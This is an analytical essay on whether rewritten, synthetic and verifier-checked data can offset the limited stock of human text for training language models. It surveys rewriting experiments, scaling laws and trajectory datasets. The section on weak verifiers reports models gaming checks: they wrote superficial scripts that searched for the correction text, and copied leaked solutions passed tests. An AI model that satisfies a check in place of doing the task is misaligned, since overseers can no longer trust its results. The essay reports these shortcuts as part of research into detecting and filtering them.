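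Even if a fivefold speed-up applied in full to a developer in that position, it would postpone the ceiling by 22 months at 2.4-fold annual growth. But the speed-up in the study by Kang and colleagues doesn't carry over directly. The study's baseline was unfiltered text, while Epoch's effective stock counts only text good enough to use, so Epoch's estimate already includes part of the gain. The pages the study rewrote also came from a crawl much larger than any training run, so the mixtures could draw on as many different human pages as the web-only runs did.

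DatologyAI ran a small test with a fixed supply. It trained models with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, starting from 10 billion tokens of selected web text:

| Training data | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| The same 10 billion tokens, read twice | 45.5% |
| 20 billion tokens of different web text | 46.2% |
| 10 billion tokens, plus text that a model wrote to continue the passages | 46.2% |
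| 10 billion tokens, plus rewritten versions of them | 49.2% |

Rewriting beat even the run with twice as much human text. DatologyAI's full method did better, at 50.4%, and the company concludes that good synthetic data can break through the "data wall". But a lack of new text hardly mattered in this test, because training on the same text twice instead of adding new text lowered the score by only 0.7 points. The company also acknowledges that the generator in the continuation test had been trained on far more than 20 billion tokens and may have added knowledge from that training. The rewritten text could also contain knowledge added by its generator.

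Moonshot tested human text under more demanding conditions for *Kimi K2*. The researchers trained an early version of the model further on encyclopedia text in three ways, then evaluated it on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| Training text | Passes | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 10 | 23.8% |
| One rewritten version | 10 | 27.4% |
| Ten rewritten versions | 1 | 28.9% |

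A single rewritten version accounts for 3.6 of the 5.2 points gained, and the other nine together add only 1.6, which suggests that the value of further versions falls quickly. Moonshot apparently saw little reason to make ten versions in practice, since it rewrote each of its larger knowledge collections at most twice. It calls the use of synthetic data for continued scaling an open research question, because rewriting on a large scale could introduce factual errors and might not suit every subject. The test measures recall of facts, so it doesn't show whether rewriting also improves reasoning or general language ability.

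*SynthLLM* (Microsoft Research, 2025) tests a method that extracts concepts from web documents, combines concepts from different documents into new questions, and has a model answer them. Performance improved predictably with more of this data, but only slightly after about 300 billion tokens. Microsoft Research also reports that a model with 8 billion parameters needs one trillion tokens to get close to its best performance, and one with 3 billion needs four trillion. Those figures are hard to reconcile with a plateau at 300 billion unless the last small gains take most of the data. Epoch's effective stock is a thousand times 300 billion tokens. The models were already trained when they received this data, so the result applies to adding a skill, not to replacing the text that models learn language from.

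Rewriting could increase the supply of usable text more directly by improving pages that developers now discard. In DatologyAI's tests, a model trained on good pages plus poor ones scored 45.6%. Rewriting the poor pages raised that to 48.6%, close to the 49.2% from rewriting good pages. Niklaus and colleagues found a bigger gap, with scores of 13.0 from rewriting poor pages and 14.3 from rewriting good ones, but both beat the 11.8 from good pages alone. If about 20% of web text is usable now, making all the rest usable would multiply the supply by five, again worth 22 months. That is an upper limit, because some pages, such as spam, contain little for a model to learn even after rewriting.

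In *From Data to Device* (2026), the developers of a German model tried this on more text, rewriting 84 billion tokens of pages rated low for educational value. A model trained only on the rewritten text did about as well as models trained on original pages with higher ratings. The rewritten text came to 73 billion tokens, 13% fewer than the original, probably because the generator left out repetition and chatter.

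## Experiments in which human text is scarce

Several teams have tested generated text under an artificial shortage of human text, giving every model the same small amount of it while increasing the compute. Generated text is then useful only if it improves a model more than another pass through the human text would.

Chai and Xiong found that when the stock of human text is fixed, the best use of extra compute is to increase the model's size and the number of epochs together, until at some finite budget the loss stops falling. A poorly tuned model trained only on human text stops improving too soon, which makes the further reduction from generated text look larger than it is.

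### Getting more out of the same text

Ordinary training settings are a weak baseline when text is scarce. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) limited their models to 200 million tokens of web text but put no limit on compute. With the usual settings, adding epochs or parameters eventually raised the loss, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The models were overfitting, which means memorising their training text instead of learning patterns that apply to other text.

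The team reduced overfitting with weight decay, which shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every training step and so makes memorising harder. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With it, loss kept falling as models grew to 1.4 billion parameters, 140 times the Chinchilla size for that amount of text. The team also tried ensembling, which trains several models on the same text in different random orders and averages their predictions. Each model learns somewhat different things, and three 300-million-parameter models together beat the estimated limit for a single model of any size.

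| Training method | Human text an ordinary model would need to match it |
| --- | --- |
| Strong weight decay, one model of 1.4 billion parameters | 2.09 times as much |
| Strong weight decay, one infinitely large model (estimated) | 2.29 times as much |
| Five models of 1.4 billion parameters | 3.75 times as much |
| Infinitely many, infinitely large models (estimated) | 5.17 times as much |

The ordinary model had already been trained on its text as many times as was useful, so these gains are in addition to those from repetition. The team found similar gains with stocks of up to 1.6 billion tokens.

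This gain takes a very large amount of compute, though. The five-model ensemble had 35 parameters for each token of text, about 700 times the Chinchilla proportion. Training an ensemble with 35 parameters per token on the roughly 100 trillion distinct tokens behind Epoch AI's estimate, with about 16 epochs per model, would take roughly 3 × 10^31 operations. That is over 150 times the largest training run that Epoch thought feasible by 2030, so a frontier developer could get only part of the gain.

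The same study also tested synthetic data. An ensemble of eight models generated text without any prompt, and a single new model trained on a mixture of that text and the original kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage. Even text from one model with 300 million parameters improved a fresh model of the same size. The models that generated the text had learned only from the 200 million tokens, so a model can benefit from synthetic text that adds no outside knowledge.

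### Many versions of one document

The Stanford team then added rewritten text to this stronger baseline in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026). They again used 200 million tokens of web text, in 164,000 documents, and trained models with 300 million parameters. Llama 3.1 8B, an outside model from Meta, rewrote each document up to 32 times in the style of a Wikipedia article. The main test used held-out pages from the original web dataset, so imitating the rewriter's style gave a model no advantage.

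Loss fell as the number of rewritten versions grew, from 3.55 without rewriting to 3.41 near 32 versions, where it levelled off. The team estimates that reaching the same loss with human text alone would take 1.48 times as much of it. The 32 versions came to about 3.7 billion tokens, over 18 times the human stock. They had the same effect as about 96 million extra human tokens, so on average a rewritten token helped about a fortieth as much as a human one.

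Arranging the generated text differently made it more useful. Training normally shuffles documents, so versions of the same page rarely appear together. The team instead joined the versions of each page into one long "megadoc" with the original at the end, so the model had to predict the detailed original after reading looser versions of it. In a second method, the generator inserted explanations throughout the original, giving background or reasoning that connects one passage to the next.

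| Use of generated text, at 32 generations per document | Equivalent multiple of the human text | Gain in average benchmark accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shuffled rewrites | 1.48 | 5% |
| Rewrites joined into megadocs | 1.64 | 6% |
| Explanations inserted into the original | 1.80 | 9% |

The explanations were also shorter than the rewrites. Each of their tokens was still worth only about a fourteenth of a human token. But the advantage of both kinds of megadoc grew with the number of generations, so it may keep growing beyond 32.

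These gains also add to those from ensembling. All three methods lowered the estimated limit for an ensemble by at least 0.12. Under the team's scaling law, a reduction of 0.12 is equivalent to having about 1.5 times as much text. A model's unprompted output did not lower that limit, which suggests that such output helps for the same reason ensembling does.

The main weakness is that the outside generator had learned from about 15 trillion tokens, or 75,000 times the stock. Kim and colleagues argue that copying its knowledge isn't the main cause of the gains, because they were larger for a model with 1.5 billion parameters than for one with 300 million. They also cite an earlier experiment with Llama 3.1 8B and 1.3 million tokens of articles. Training on the articles repeatedly improved the model's accuracy on questions about them by up to 3.5%, while training on 840 million tokens of its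 own rewrites improved it by 16.6%. This is good evidence that a model can learn from its own rewrites, but Llama 3.1 8B had already learned to read and write from trillions of other tokens.

### A scaling law for rewriting

*Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* reports experiments with much less outside help. Nicholas Roberts, Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues, from Princeton, Stanford and the trading firm Jane Street, fitted a formula that predicts loss from the usual quantities and from the rewrite fraction R, which is the share of training tokens that are rewritten documents:

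L = A/N^a + B/D^b + E(R) + F(R, D, T)

The first two terms are the model and data terms of the ordinary scaling law. E(R) is the lowest loss that any model could reach, which now depends on the rewrite fraction. F is a penalty for repeating human text, and T is the size of the human stock in tokens. The formula for the lowest loss is:

E(R) = E₀ − u·log(1 − (1 − p)R) − v·log(q + (1 − q)R)

Human text covers some of the test material better, and rewrites cover other parts better. The sizes of those two parts are u and v, while p and q measure how well the other kind of text covers each. As R rises, the first logarithm raises the minimum loss because the model gets less human text, and the second lowers it because the rewrites fill gaps. The team measured loss in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of a test text, on a collection called Paloma that gives equal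 weight to 16 kinds of text. The fitted constants give these values:

| Rewrite fraction | Lowest possible loss, in bits per byte |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.806 |
| 10% | 0.730 |
| 33% | 0.723 |
| 50% | 0.725 |
| 100% | 0.790 |

By this formula, the first tenth of rewritten text brings over 90% of the possible gain. The formula assumes that rewriting changes only the loss a model eventually approaches, not how fast the model approaches it.

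With a rewriter of N_r parameters, the total compute for training and rewriting is:

C = 6ND + 4N_r·R·D

The equation leaves out the cost of training the rewriter.

The team first fitted the law to runs with plentiful human text, using rewrites from an outside model, SmolLM2-1.7B. The best fraction of rewritten text rose from under 10% at 3 × 10^18 operations to 32% at 10^22. Most of that rise is probably because rewriting takes a smaller share of the compute at larger budgets. At the smaller budget, the best model has about 0.3 billion parameters, and rewriting a third of its text with a model almost six times its size would take more compute than training it. At the larger budget, the best model has 22 billion parameters, and rewriting adds less than 2% to the compute.

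The law predicted the loss of the 22-billion-parameter model to within 1.1%, although that run used 33 times as much compute as any in the fit. The model scored 0.983 bits per byte, against 1.061 for a model of the same size trained on human text alone. It beat its rewriter on 10 of the 16 kinds of text with about a tenth of the rewriter's training compute, though its average score was slightly worse (0.983 against 0.972).

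The comparison with the rewriter is less impressive than it sounds, because the text-only model also beat the rewriter on six kinds of text. In addition, the rewriter was the instruction-tuned version of SmolLM2, which predicts these texts worse than the original version does. The 22-billion-parameter model beat the original on only three kinds of text.

About a third of the improvement over text alone came from programming languages, which were in SmolLM2's training data but largely missing from the human dataset. On Wikipedia and two general web collections, C4 and RefinedWeb, loss changed by 0.01 or less, and the fitted best fraction of rewritten text stayed at zero across the tested range of compute. When DCLM, a stronger web dataset, replaced the FineWeb-Edu pages used in the main runs, the best fraction fell to about 8%, and rewriting lowered the minimum loss by 0.006 instead of 0.083.

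The large run does weaken one sceptical forecast, that paraphrasing stops helping beyond 7 billion parameters. Roberts and colleagues infer this limit from the scaling law in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), which compared paraphrases with repetition in models of 14 million to 600 million parameters. Their own model was three times the 7-billion limit and still benefited from paraphrasing, at least on the Paloma average.

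### Rewriting a stock of 5 billion tokens

In the second part of the study, the team limited human text to 5 billion tokens. For each model size, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, it trained a rewriter of the same size on one pass through that text. A model trained only on web pages can't follow instructions well, so the team tuned each rewriter on 7 million tokens of sample rewrites by GLM-5.2, a much stronger outside model. The samples contained about 0.14% as many tokens as the human text, so they could add little outside knowledge. Each rewriter then turned the documents into tables, tutorials, lists of questions and answers, and mathematical explanations.

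The repetition penalty matters in this setting:

F = P·(1 − R)^s·max(0, (1 − R)D/T − 1)

The model reads (1 − R)D human tokens, so it passes through the stock (1 − R)D/T times. The first pass has no penalty, and each later pass adds the same amount to it. Lovelace and colleagues found that the damage from repetition grows faster with each pass, but their exponent fitted these runs slightly worse than a linear penalty. The factor (1 − R)^s reduces the penalty further when rewritten text dilutes the repeated text.

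The table applies the fitted constants for the 3-billion-parameter model at the largest budget, which would pay for 24 passes through the human text.

| Rewrite fraction | Passes through the human text | Rewritten tokens | Repetition penalty, in bits per byte |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 24 | 0 | 0.400 |
| 47% | 9.7 | 43 billion | 0.040 |
| 71% | 4.7 | 58 billion | 0.005 |

Models trained only on human text got worse when the training budget went beyond three passes over that text. Models trained on a mixture of human and rewritten text kept improving for longer, and the best mixture beat the best run on human text alone at every model size. For the largest model, the best share of rewritten text rose from 13% at the smallest budget to 71% at the largest.

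At the largest budget, the text-only model with 3 billion parameters finished at 1.512 and the best mixture at about 1.165. Much of that gap comes from training the text-only model for too long. Its best saved version scored 1.241, which is still substantially behind the mixture. A better recipe might narrow the gap further, because Kim and colleagues got useful training from 8 to 16 passes with strong weight decay.

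The study's formula for fresh text allows a rough estimate of this gain as a multiple of the human text, a figure the study doesn't report. A model with 3 billion parameters would need about 30 to 40 billion fresh tokens to reach a loss of 1.165, or six to eight times the stock of human text. That multiple includes the benefit of repetition, and a 1% error in the predicted loss would change it by about a third.

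A larger rewriter made little difference at the best mixtures. When a 1-billion-parameter model trained on rewrites from a 3-billion-parameter model, it closed at most 22% of the gap between the two sizes. Training the rewriter on more outside data had a clearer effect. SmolLM2's full tuning recipe lowered the loss by another 0.046 on average, and 80% of that reduction came from programming languages and one broad web collection. A rewriter's tuning data can evidently add knowledge that the stock lacks.

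Rewriting was less useful for answering questions. On a set of knowledge and common-sense questions, human text alone was best for the 3-billion-parameter model at budgets of up to six passes, and for the smallest model at seven of the eight budgets. Errors in the rewrites may partly explain this. The published samples include wrong arithmetic, invented details and a statement that contradicts the source, but the team didn't measure how common such errors were.

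### Training the rewriter to be faithful

A developer can reduce those errors by training the rewriter for accuracy. Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, did this with a method called SynPro. One generator rephrases each document, and another turns it into questions, analyses or other formats. Reinforcement learning rewards both generators for writing well, staying faithful to the source, and producing text that the model being trained has not yet learned. When that model stops improving, the generators receive more training and write a new batch.

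Training with the faithfulness reward raised the share of the generator's reformatted texts that were faithful to their source from 35% to 96% in a sample of 1,000 documents. Without any reinforcement learning, SynPro lost about half of its advantage over repetition.

In most runs, Yu and Xiong gave each model a tenth of its Chinchilla-optimal text. They report results in effective tokens, which they define as the amount of fresh text that, in one pass, would give the same average score on nine benchmarks.

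| Parameters | Human text | Value with repetition alone | Value with SynPro | SynPro compared with repetition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 million | 0.4 billion tokens | 2.9 billion | 9.9 billion | 3.4 times |
| 400 million | 0.8 billion tokens | 6.6 billion | 34.1 billion | 5.2 times |
| 400 million | 1.2 billion tokens | 7.9 billion | 67.6 billion | 8.6 times |
| 1.1 billion | 2.2 billion tokens | 15.5 billion | 57.4 billion | 3.7 times |
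| 2 billion | 4 billion tokens | 21.8 billion | 73.9 billion | 3.4 times |

With SynPro, the original stock of human text is worth 18 to 56 times its size in fresh text. These are the largest multiples in any of the studies, and they are probably too high. A small model trained on so much text barely improves with more, so a slight difference in score corresponds to a very large difference in tokens. Increasing fresh text from 48 billion to 61 billion tokens raised the 400-million-parameter model's average score by only 0.12 points.

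Loss implies a much smaller multiple than the 3.7 times that Yu and Xiong calculate from benchmarks. On held-out web text, SynPro lowered the loss of the 1.1-billion-parameter model from 2.855 to 2.771. By the Chinchilla formula, starting from 15.5 billion effective tokens, the same reduction would take about 1.9 times as much text. The law that Kim and colleagues fitted to text from the same web dataset gives about 1.5 times, close to their own result for simple rephrasing. Neither formula was fitted to these models.

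The choice of benchmarks may explain some of the difference. The 1.1-billion-parameter SynPro model had a slightly higher average score than a model trained on 56.8 billion fresh tokens. It scored 5.2 points higher on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, but 3.4 points lower on HellaSwag, which tests how well a model continues a passage. Much of the generated text consists of questions and answers, which may have prepared the model better for CommonsenseQA than for HellaSwag.

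The gains don't seem to require a stronger generator. When Yu and Xiong built one from their own text-only model with 400 million parameters, SynPro was worth 4.8 times as much as repetition, compared with 5.2 times for the outside generator. They still used outside models to judge the writing and an outside collection of tasks to tune the generator. Generating the text and training the generator took 19% of the total computing time for the 1.1-billion-parameter model.

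### How far a multiplier moves the date

If a method multiplies the effective stock by k and training corpora grow g-fold a year, the date when text runs out moves back by:

delay in years = log(k)/log(g)

A factor of 5 corresponds to 1.8 years at Epoch's growth rate of 2.4 times a year (log 5 / log 2.4 = 0.699/0.380, in base 10). The last column uses the slower rate at which the largest disclosed corpora have grown since 2024.

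| Factor | Effective stock, starting from 300 trillion tokens | Delay at 2.4-fold growth | Delay at 1.6-fold growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 600 trillion | 0.8 years | 1.5 years |
| 5 | 1,500 trillion | 1.8 years | 3.4 years |
| 10 | 3,000 trillion | 2.6 years | 4.9 years |

The factor of 1.48 from simple rephrasing would extend scaling by about five months at 2.4-fold annual growth. SynPro's factor of 3.4 for the largest model would extend it by 17 months, if the benchmark-based estimate is right.

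Epoch's estimate of 300 trillion tokens already allows for repetition, so the right multiplier is the gain over repeated text. In the SynPro run with 0.8 billion human tokens, for example, the result was worth 43 times the stock but only 5.2 times as much as repetition. Multiplying 300 trillion by 5.2 gives a delay of 1.9 years. Multiplying it by 43 would count repetition twice and give 4.3 years.

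Multiplying the effective stock of human text by even a modest factor could be enough for a while, because compute is limited too. At the Chinchilla ratio, the largest training run Epoch thought feasible by 2030 would use about 800 trillion tokens, or 2.7 times that stock. A developer that overtrained its models would need more.

Nobody has measured these factors near that scale. The largest fixed stock in these experiments was 5 billion tokens, about 1/20,000 of the distinct text behind Epoch's estimate, and the largest model trained on a fixed stock had 3 billion parameters. The evidence is mixed on how the gains change with model size. Kim and colleagues found larger gains in larger models, but SynPro's advantage over repetition fell from 5.2 times to 3.4 times as models grew from 400 million to 2 billion parameters. The weak results on DCLM are another reason for caution, because Epoch's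 effective stock is also filtered text.

Most of these studies also rely mainly on loss on web text, which is weak evidence of whether rewriting would improve a model's advanced mathematics or programming. They cover only one generation of models, whereas a developer that depended on rewriting for years would eventually use rewriters trained on rewritten text. Yu and Xiong updated their generators between batches but trained the same model on all the batches, so their experiment doesn't show whether errors would build up from one model to the next.

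## Generated data that can be checked

Errors can build up in rewritten text because developers have no easy way to find them. In code, mathematics and games, a program can often check the output by running generated code against tests, checking each step of a formal proof, or playing a game to the end to determine who won. Such a procedure is called a verifier. The simplest way to use one is rejection sampling, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and the developer keeps only those that pass.

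Suppose a model solves a certain problem 10% of the time and makes 50 independent attempts. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) gives the standard formula for the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, where p is the success rate per attempt:

1 − (1 − p)^k = 1 − 0.9^50 ≈ 0.995

With a perfect verifier, the developer gets at least one correct solution more than 99% of the time, and about five on average. Although the model is wrong in nine attempts out of ten, every solution that passes the check is correct, so the resulting data contains information that the model couldn't reliably produce by itself.

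The compute needed rises quickly as problems get harder. The last column shows the usual two operations per parameter for generating a token, divided by the success rate.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of a correct solution in 50 attempts | Operations per parameter for each token kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 99.5% | 20 |
| 1% | 39.5% | 200 |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 2,000 |

Even at a 10% success rate, generating the data takes over three times as much computing as training a model of the same size on it.

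*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 82.9% of the problems in MATH, a set of mathematics problems, at least once when given 100 attempts for each problem, and 98.44% when given 10,000. Finding the correct attempts is harder. Without an automatic verifier, common ways of choosing an answer, such as a majority vote, stopped improving at about 100 attempts.

Reinforcement learning uses the verifier's result as a reward, and training makes successful attempts more likely. As the model improves, so do the new attempts it trains on. But if it never solves a problem, it has no successful attempts at that problem to learn from. Tramel cites research suggesting that reinforcement learning mainly amplifies patterns from pretraining, which would mean that pretraining limits what it can achieve. Training can even narrow the range of problems a model can solve. *When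 RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* warns that a model may get better at solving problems on the first attempt while solving fewer of them at least once in 256 attempts.

### Self-play and the case for other checks

The best-known success of this approach is in the board game Go. AlphaGo beat the world champion in 2016, and its successors AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learned without any human games. As Narayanan and Kapoor describe in AI Snake Oil, these systems used a lot of computation to play fairly good games against themselves, then trained a neural network on those games. They then used the improved network with more computation to produce better games for the next round of training.

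Narayanan and Kapoor think self-play worked in Go because the game is self-contained. The rules determine which moves are legal and who wins, so the system needs no facts from outside the game. They therefore expected similar gains to be rare elsewhere, with code as a possible exception.

The opposing view is that people can build checks for many valuable tasks. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes optimists who expect AI to generate synthetic data and learning environments for its successors. One argument for this view is that judging work is easier than producing it. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), from Meta and New York University, reports that even imperfect verifiers prevented model collapse in experiments that included news summarisation, which has no exact check.

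Ordinary work can also produce checks. In *SWE-Universe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 33.3 million pull requests (proposed changes to software) from the website GitHub. They kept about a million that came with tests and usually a description of the problem. A model then set up each piece of software and wrote a check that had to fail on the original code and pass on the corrected code. The final collection has 807,693 tasks.

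That is a lot of checkable tasks, though only 2.4% of the pull requests the team started with. Some of the others were excluded only because they were too large or lacked a linked description, so the share that can be checked could be higher. But programmers routinely write tests, and people in few other professions do. Both sides could be right if a few domains supply millions of checkable tasks and most supply almost none.

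### Weak verifiers

Most checks on code are imperfect. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) points out that unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones, let some wrong solutions through. So do language models acting as judges. If a verifier accepts every correct solution and a fraction f of the wrong ones, the share of errors in the accepted data is:

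(1 − p)f / (p + (1 − p)f)

If the test accepts 5% of wrong solutions (f = 5%), errors make up about 5% of the accepted solutions to a problem that the model solves half the time. That share rises to 31% when the model's success rate is 10%, and to 83% when it is 1%. A test that works well on easy problems can therefore let through mostly wrong solutions to hard ones, where developers most need new data.

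Tests written by models have serious gaps. In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) had programmers review such tests for 300 Python samples. Only 21% were correct and complete, and another 54% were correct but missed some cases. The tests also rejected good solutions, since 49% of the solutions that failed them passed tests written by junior experts.

Stricter testing helped only up to a point. Requiring solutions to pass two tests instead of one raised the trained model's score by 3 points, but requiring more than two lowered it, because the stricter filter removed more of the hard problems. Accepting solutions that passed 60 to 80% of their tests often worked better than requiring them to pass every test. Still, training on solutions that passed gave scores 3 points higher than training on solutions to the same 41,000 problems that failed.

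A weak verifier can also teach a model to satisfy the check instead of doing the task. In *SWE-Universe*, models asked to write a check sometimes wrote a script that only searched the source files for the text of the correction, which distinguishes the corrected code from the original without running the program. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a check that distinguished the two versions in 85.0% of cases, but only 77.8% of cases also passed an inspection for such shortcuts. Chen and colleagues built this inspection into the process, so a model that wrote a superficial script had to try again.

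Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA dealt with a similar shortcut in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*. They removed training examples in which a model had found the solution in a project's history or on the internet. A copied solution can pass every test, and a model trained on such examples could learn to search for leaked answers. Neither study measured how far this habit would spread through training.

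*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies repeated filtering in theory, using linear regression. The verifier accepts examples that agree closely enough with its estimate of the correct rule. Filtering reduces random error at first, but over many rounds the model converges on the verifier's estimate, including its mistakes. A stricter filter changes how fast the model converges but not the estimate it reaches.

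Another experiment used a model that generates images of handwritten digits. The model started with 500 real images. After 40 rounds of training on its own output, filtered by a verifier, its images looked comparable to those of a model trained on all 60,000 real ones. So a good verifier can replace a lot of real data, but the model stops improving once the verifier's filtering gives it no new information.

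### Code that a computer has run

*X-Coder* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much checking generated solutions helps a model trained on them solve programming contest problems. Models invented the problems and wrote roughly eight solutions to each. The team ran the solutions on generated inputs, treated the most common output as correct, and kept the solution that did best. A model with 7 billion parameters scored 53.4% on LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems, when trained on 64,000 checked solutions, and 47.0% when trained on unchecked ones.

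That gain required 24 million program runs to check solutions to 200,000 problems. Even so, a human audit of 150 problems found that 12.7% of the chosen solutions were wrong. A majority vote can't catch a mistake that most of the models make. The solutions also came from much stronger models, so the experiment doesn't show that a leading model could improve itself this way.

Adding new problems helped more than adding new solutions to existing ones. With 64,000 examples in total, one solution to each of 64,000 problems worked better than four solutions to each of 16,000, which worked better than eight solutions to each of 8,000. Generating more solutions to the same problems can therefore increase the number of tokens much faster than their value for training.

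*Terminal-Universe* (2026) reports a smaller benefit from checking, for tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. On the easier of two sets, models trained on only the successful attempts scored 56.4, compared with 56.0 for models trained on all attempts. On the harder set, the scores were 55.4 and 53.2. The reported uncertainties are 2 to 3 points, so even the larger difference could be noise. But the filtered data did at least as well with fewer examples, including half as many on the harder set.

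### Reasoning data in pretraining

Those experiments trained finished models further. Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, tested whether worked reasoning also helps during pretraining. They trained models with 8 billion parameters from scratch on a trillion tokens each. The control model trained only on a general corpus of web pages, mathematics and code. For another model, 20% of the tokens were questions with worked answers, mostly in mathematics, science and code. The table gives average scores, in percent, immediately after pretraining.

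| Subject | General corpus only | With 20% reasoning data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 47.2 | 75.6 |
| Code | 40.9 | 49.9 |
| Science | 47.1 | 54.4 |
| Common sense and reading | 75.6 | 76.5 |

The advantage lasted through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A model whose pretraining mix also included a smaller, higher-quality reasoning dataset then averaged 56.7% on eight tests, compared with 37.9% for the control. Even with twice as much fine-tuning data, the control scored below the weakest model pretrained on reasoning data.

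This is strong evidence for adding worked reasoning early, but weaker evidence about whether verifiers help. Akter and colleagues describe the main reasoning dataset as mixed in quality, and they didn't compare checked answers with unchecked ones. The dataset was also 56% mathematics in question-and-answer form, which resembles the tests on which the model improved most.

### Records of models at work

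Developers also train on trajectories, which record a model's actions on a task and the results of each command. Chen and colleagues had a model attempt their software tasks and kept 500,000 attempts that passed the checks. Training another model on these raised its score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, from 50.3% to over 61%. On a version with more programming languages, its score rose from about 31% to over 46%. Without a comparison model trained on unfiltered attempts, it is unclear how much of these gains came from the checking.

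After reinforcement learning on the tasks, a smaller model improved from about 32% to 42% on the version with more languages. The attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning are also training data, but developers seldom count them in the size of a corpus.

Singhal and colleagues ran a more informative comparison. They trained one model on 100 billion tokens of mostly human software data, and a second on a similar mixture in which trajectories made up about a tenth. They then gave both models, and a control model that had skipped this training, the same fine-tuning.

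| Extra training before fine-tuning | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 59.7 | 55.9 | 22.9 |
| Software data without trajectories | 60.5 | 57.1 | 18.5 |
| Software data with trajectories | 63.5 | 59.6 | 25.1 |

Most of the gain came from the trajectories. The researchers caution that each result is from a single run and that differences of one or two points could be noise, especially on Terminal-Bench. They filtered out shortcuts and unfinished attempts, saved the best trajectories for fine-tuning, and used the weaker ones in this stage.

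### How many tokens checked data provides

The table lists some of the larger datasets whose sizes developers have disclosed. The figure for Nemotron-Code-v2, an NVIDIA dataset, comes from Tramel.

| Dataset | Contents | Tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nemotron-Code-v2 | Synthetic code made in five ways, such as translation between programming languages | 340 billion |
| Main dataset in *Front-Loading Reasoning* | Questions with worked answers | 336 billion |
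| Singhal and colleagues | Trajectories | 39 billion, since expanded to about 90 billion |
| *SWE-Universe* | Trajectories that passed their checks | 30 billion |
| *daVinci-Dev* (2026) | Trajectories that passed their tests | 0.7 billion |
| *daVinci-Dev* | Trajectories that failed their tests | 2.4 billion |

Together they come to about 800 billion tokens, less than 2% of the 45 trillion that DeepSeek used for V4.1-Flash. Only about 31 billion are in trajectories that developers selected or labelled as having passed tests. Adding all 800 billion to the effective stock of 300 trillion tokens that Epoch estimates would barely delay the date when text runs out.

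Some of the tokens in a trajectory may also be useless for training. When Singhal and colleagues trained a model to predict the output of commands as well as the actions, its score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 37.8% to 27.5%. Chen and colleagues also trained on command output but didn't report a comparison, so developers may still disagree about whether to include it.

The supply could remain small even if it grows a great deal. The successful trajectories in *SWE-Universe* average 60,000 tokens. If each of the 33.3 million pull requests became a task with one successful trajectory of that length, the total would be about 2 trillion tokens. Developers could collect many attempts per task, but the *X-Coder* results suggest that these would add less than new tasks. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) reports that suitable trajectories are scarce and concentrated in a limited set of tasks.

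Models can invent new tasks, as they did for *X-Coder*, but someone has to check that the tasks make sense. Wu and colleagues discarded about 37% of the *X-Coder* problems because GPT-5 never solved them, assuming that such problems were probably unclear. That filter would also remove clear problems that were too hard for GPT-5, which a developer trying to surpass the best existing model needs to keep.

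Failed attempts reduce the supply further. *SWE-Critix* (2026) describes an open collection in which 103,000 of 258,000 coding trajectories failed their tests, and in *daVinci-Dev* three-quarters failed. Because checked data adds so little volume, the reason to collect it is the skills models learn from it.

### Mathematics and software since 2024

Since 2024, AI has proved major open results in mathematics, many with proofs that a computer has checked. It also completes software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Narayanan and Kapoor were right that code might be an exception, and mathematics has turned out to be another. Models can't have copied solutions that nobody had found, so this is strong evidence against the claim that they can only repeat their training data. These results also suggest that progress can be very fast in domains with good verifiers.

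The contribution of synthetic pretraining data to this is unknown. A developer can use a verifier to select pretraining data, to reward a model in reinforcement learning, or to choose among a trained model's answers. The last use requires no generated training data. In *Large Language Monkeys*, simply giving the same model more attempts raised the share of problems it solved at least once by more than 15 percentage points. Larger models and more human-written code and mathematics may have helped too.

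Separating these causes would require the training recipes, which the leading developers don't publish. Akter and colleagues call the pretraining corpora of most leading models opaque, and Singhal and colleagues write that technical reports rarely explain how developers built their trajectory data or measure the effect of each choice. *SWE-Universe* is unusually open, but it still lacks a key comparison. It reports that Alibaba's flagship model, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, scored 75.3% on SWE-bench Verified after Alibaba applied the paper's method, but it gives no score for the same model without the method.

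### Subjects without a verifier

A program can check the dates and quotations in a history essay, but not whether the essay weighs the evidence fairly. Checked data could still help with such subjects if the reasoning models learn from mathematics and code carried over to them. The experiments so far show little sign of this. In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, mathematics scores improved by 28 points, but common-sense and reading scores improved by less than one point. Singhal and colleagues found that after 65 billion tokens of their software mixture, a larger model's knowledge score rose from 79.7 to 79.8 and its common-sense score fell from 87.5 to 86.7.

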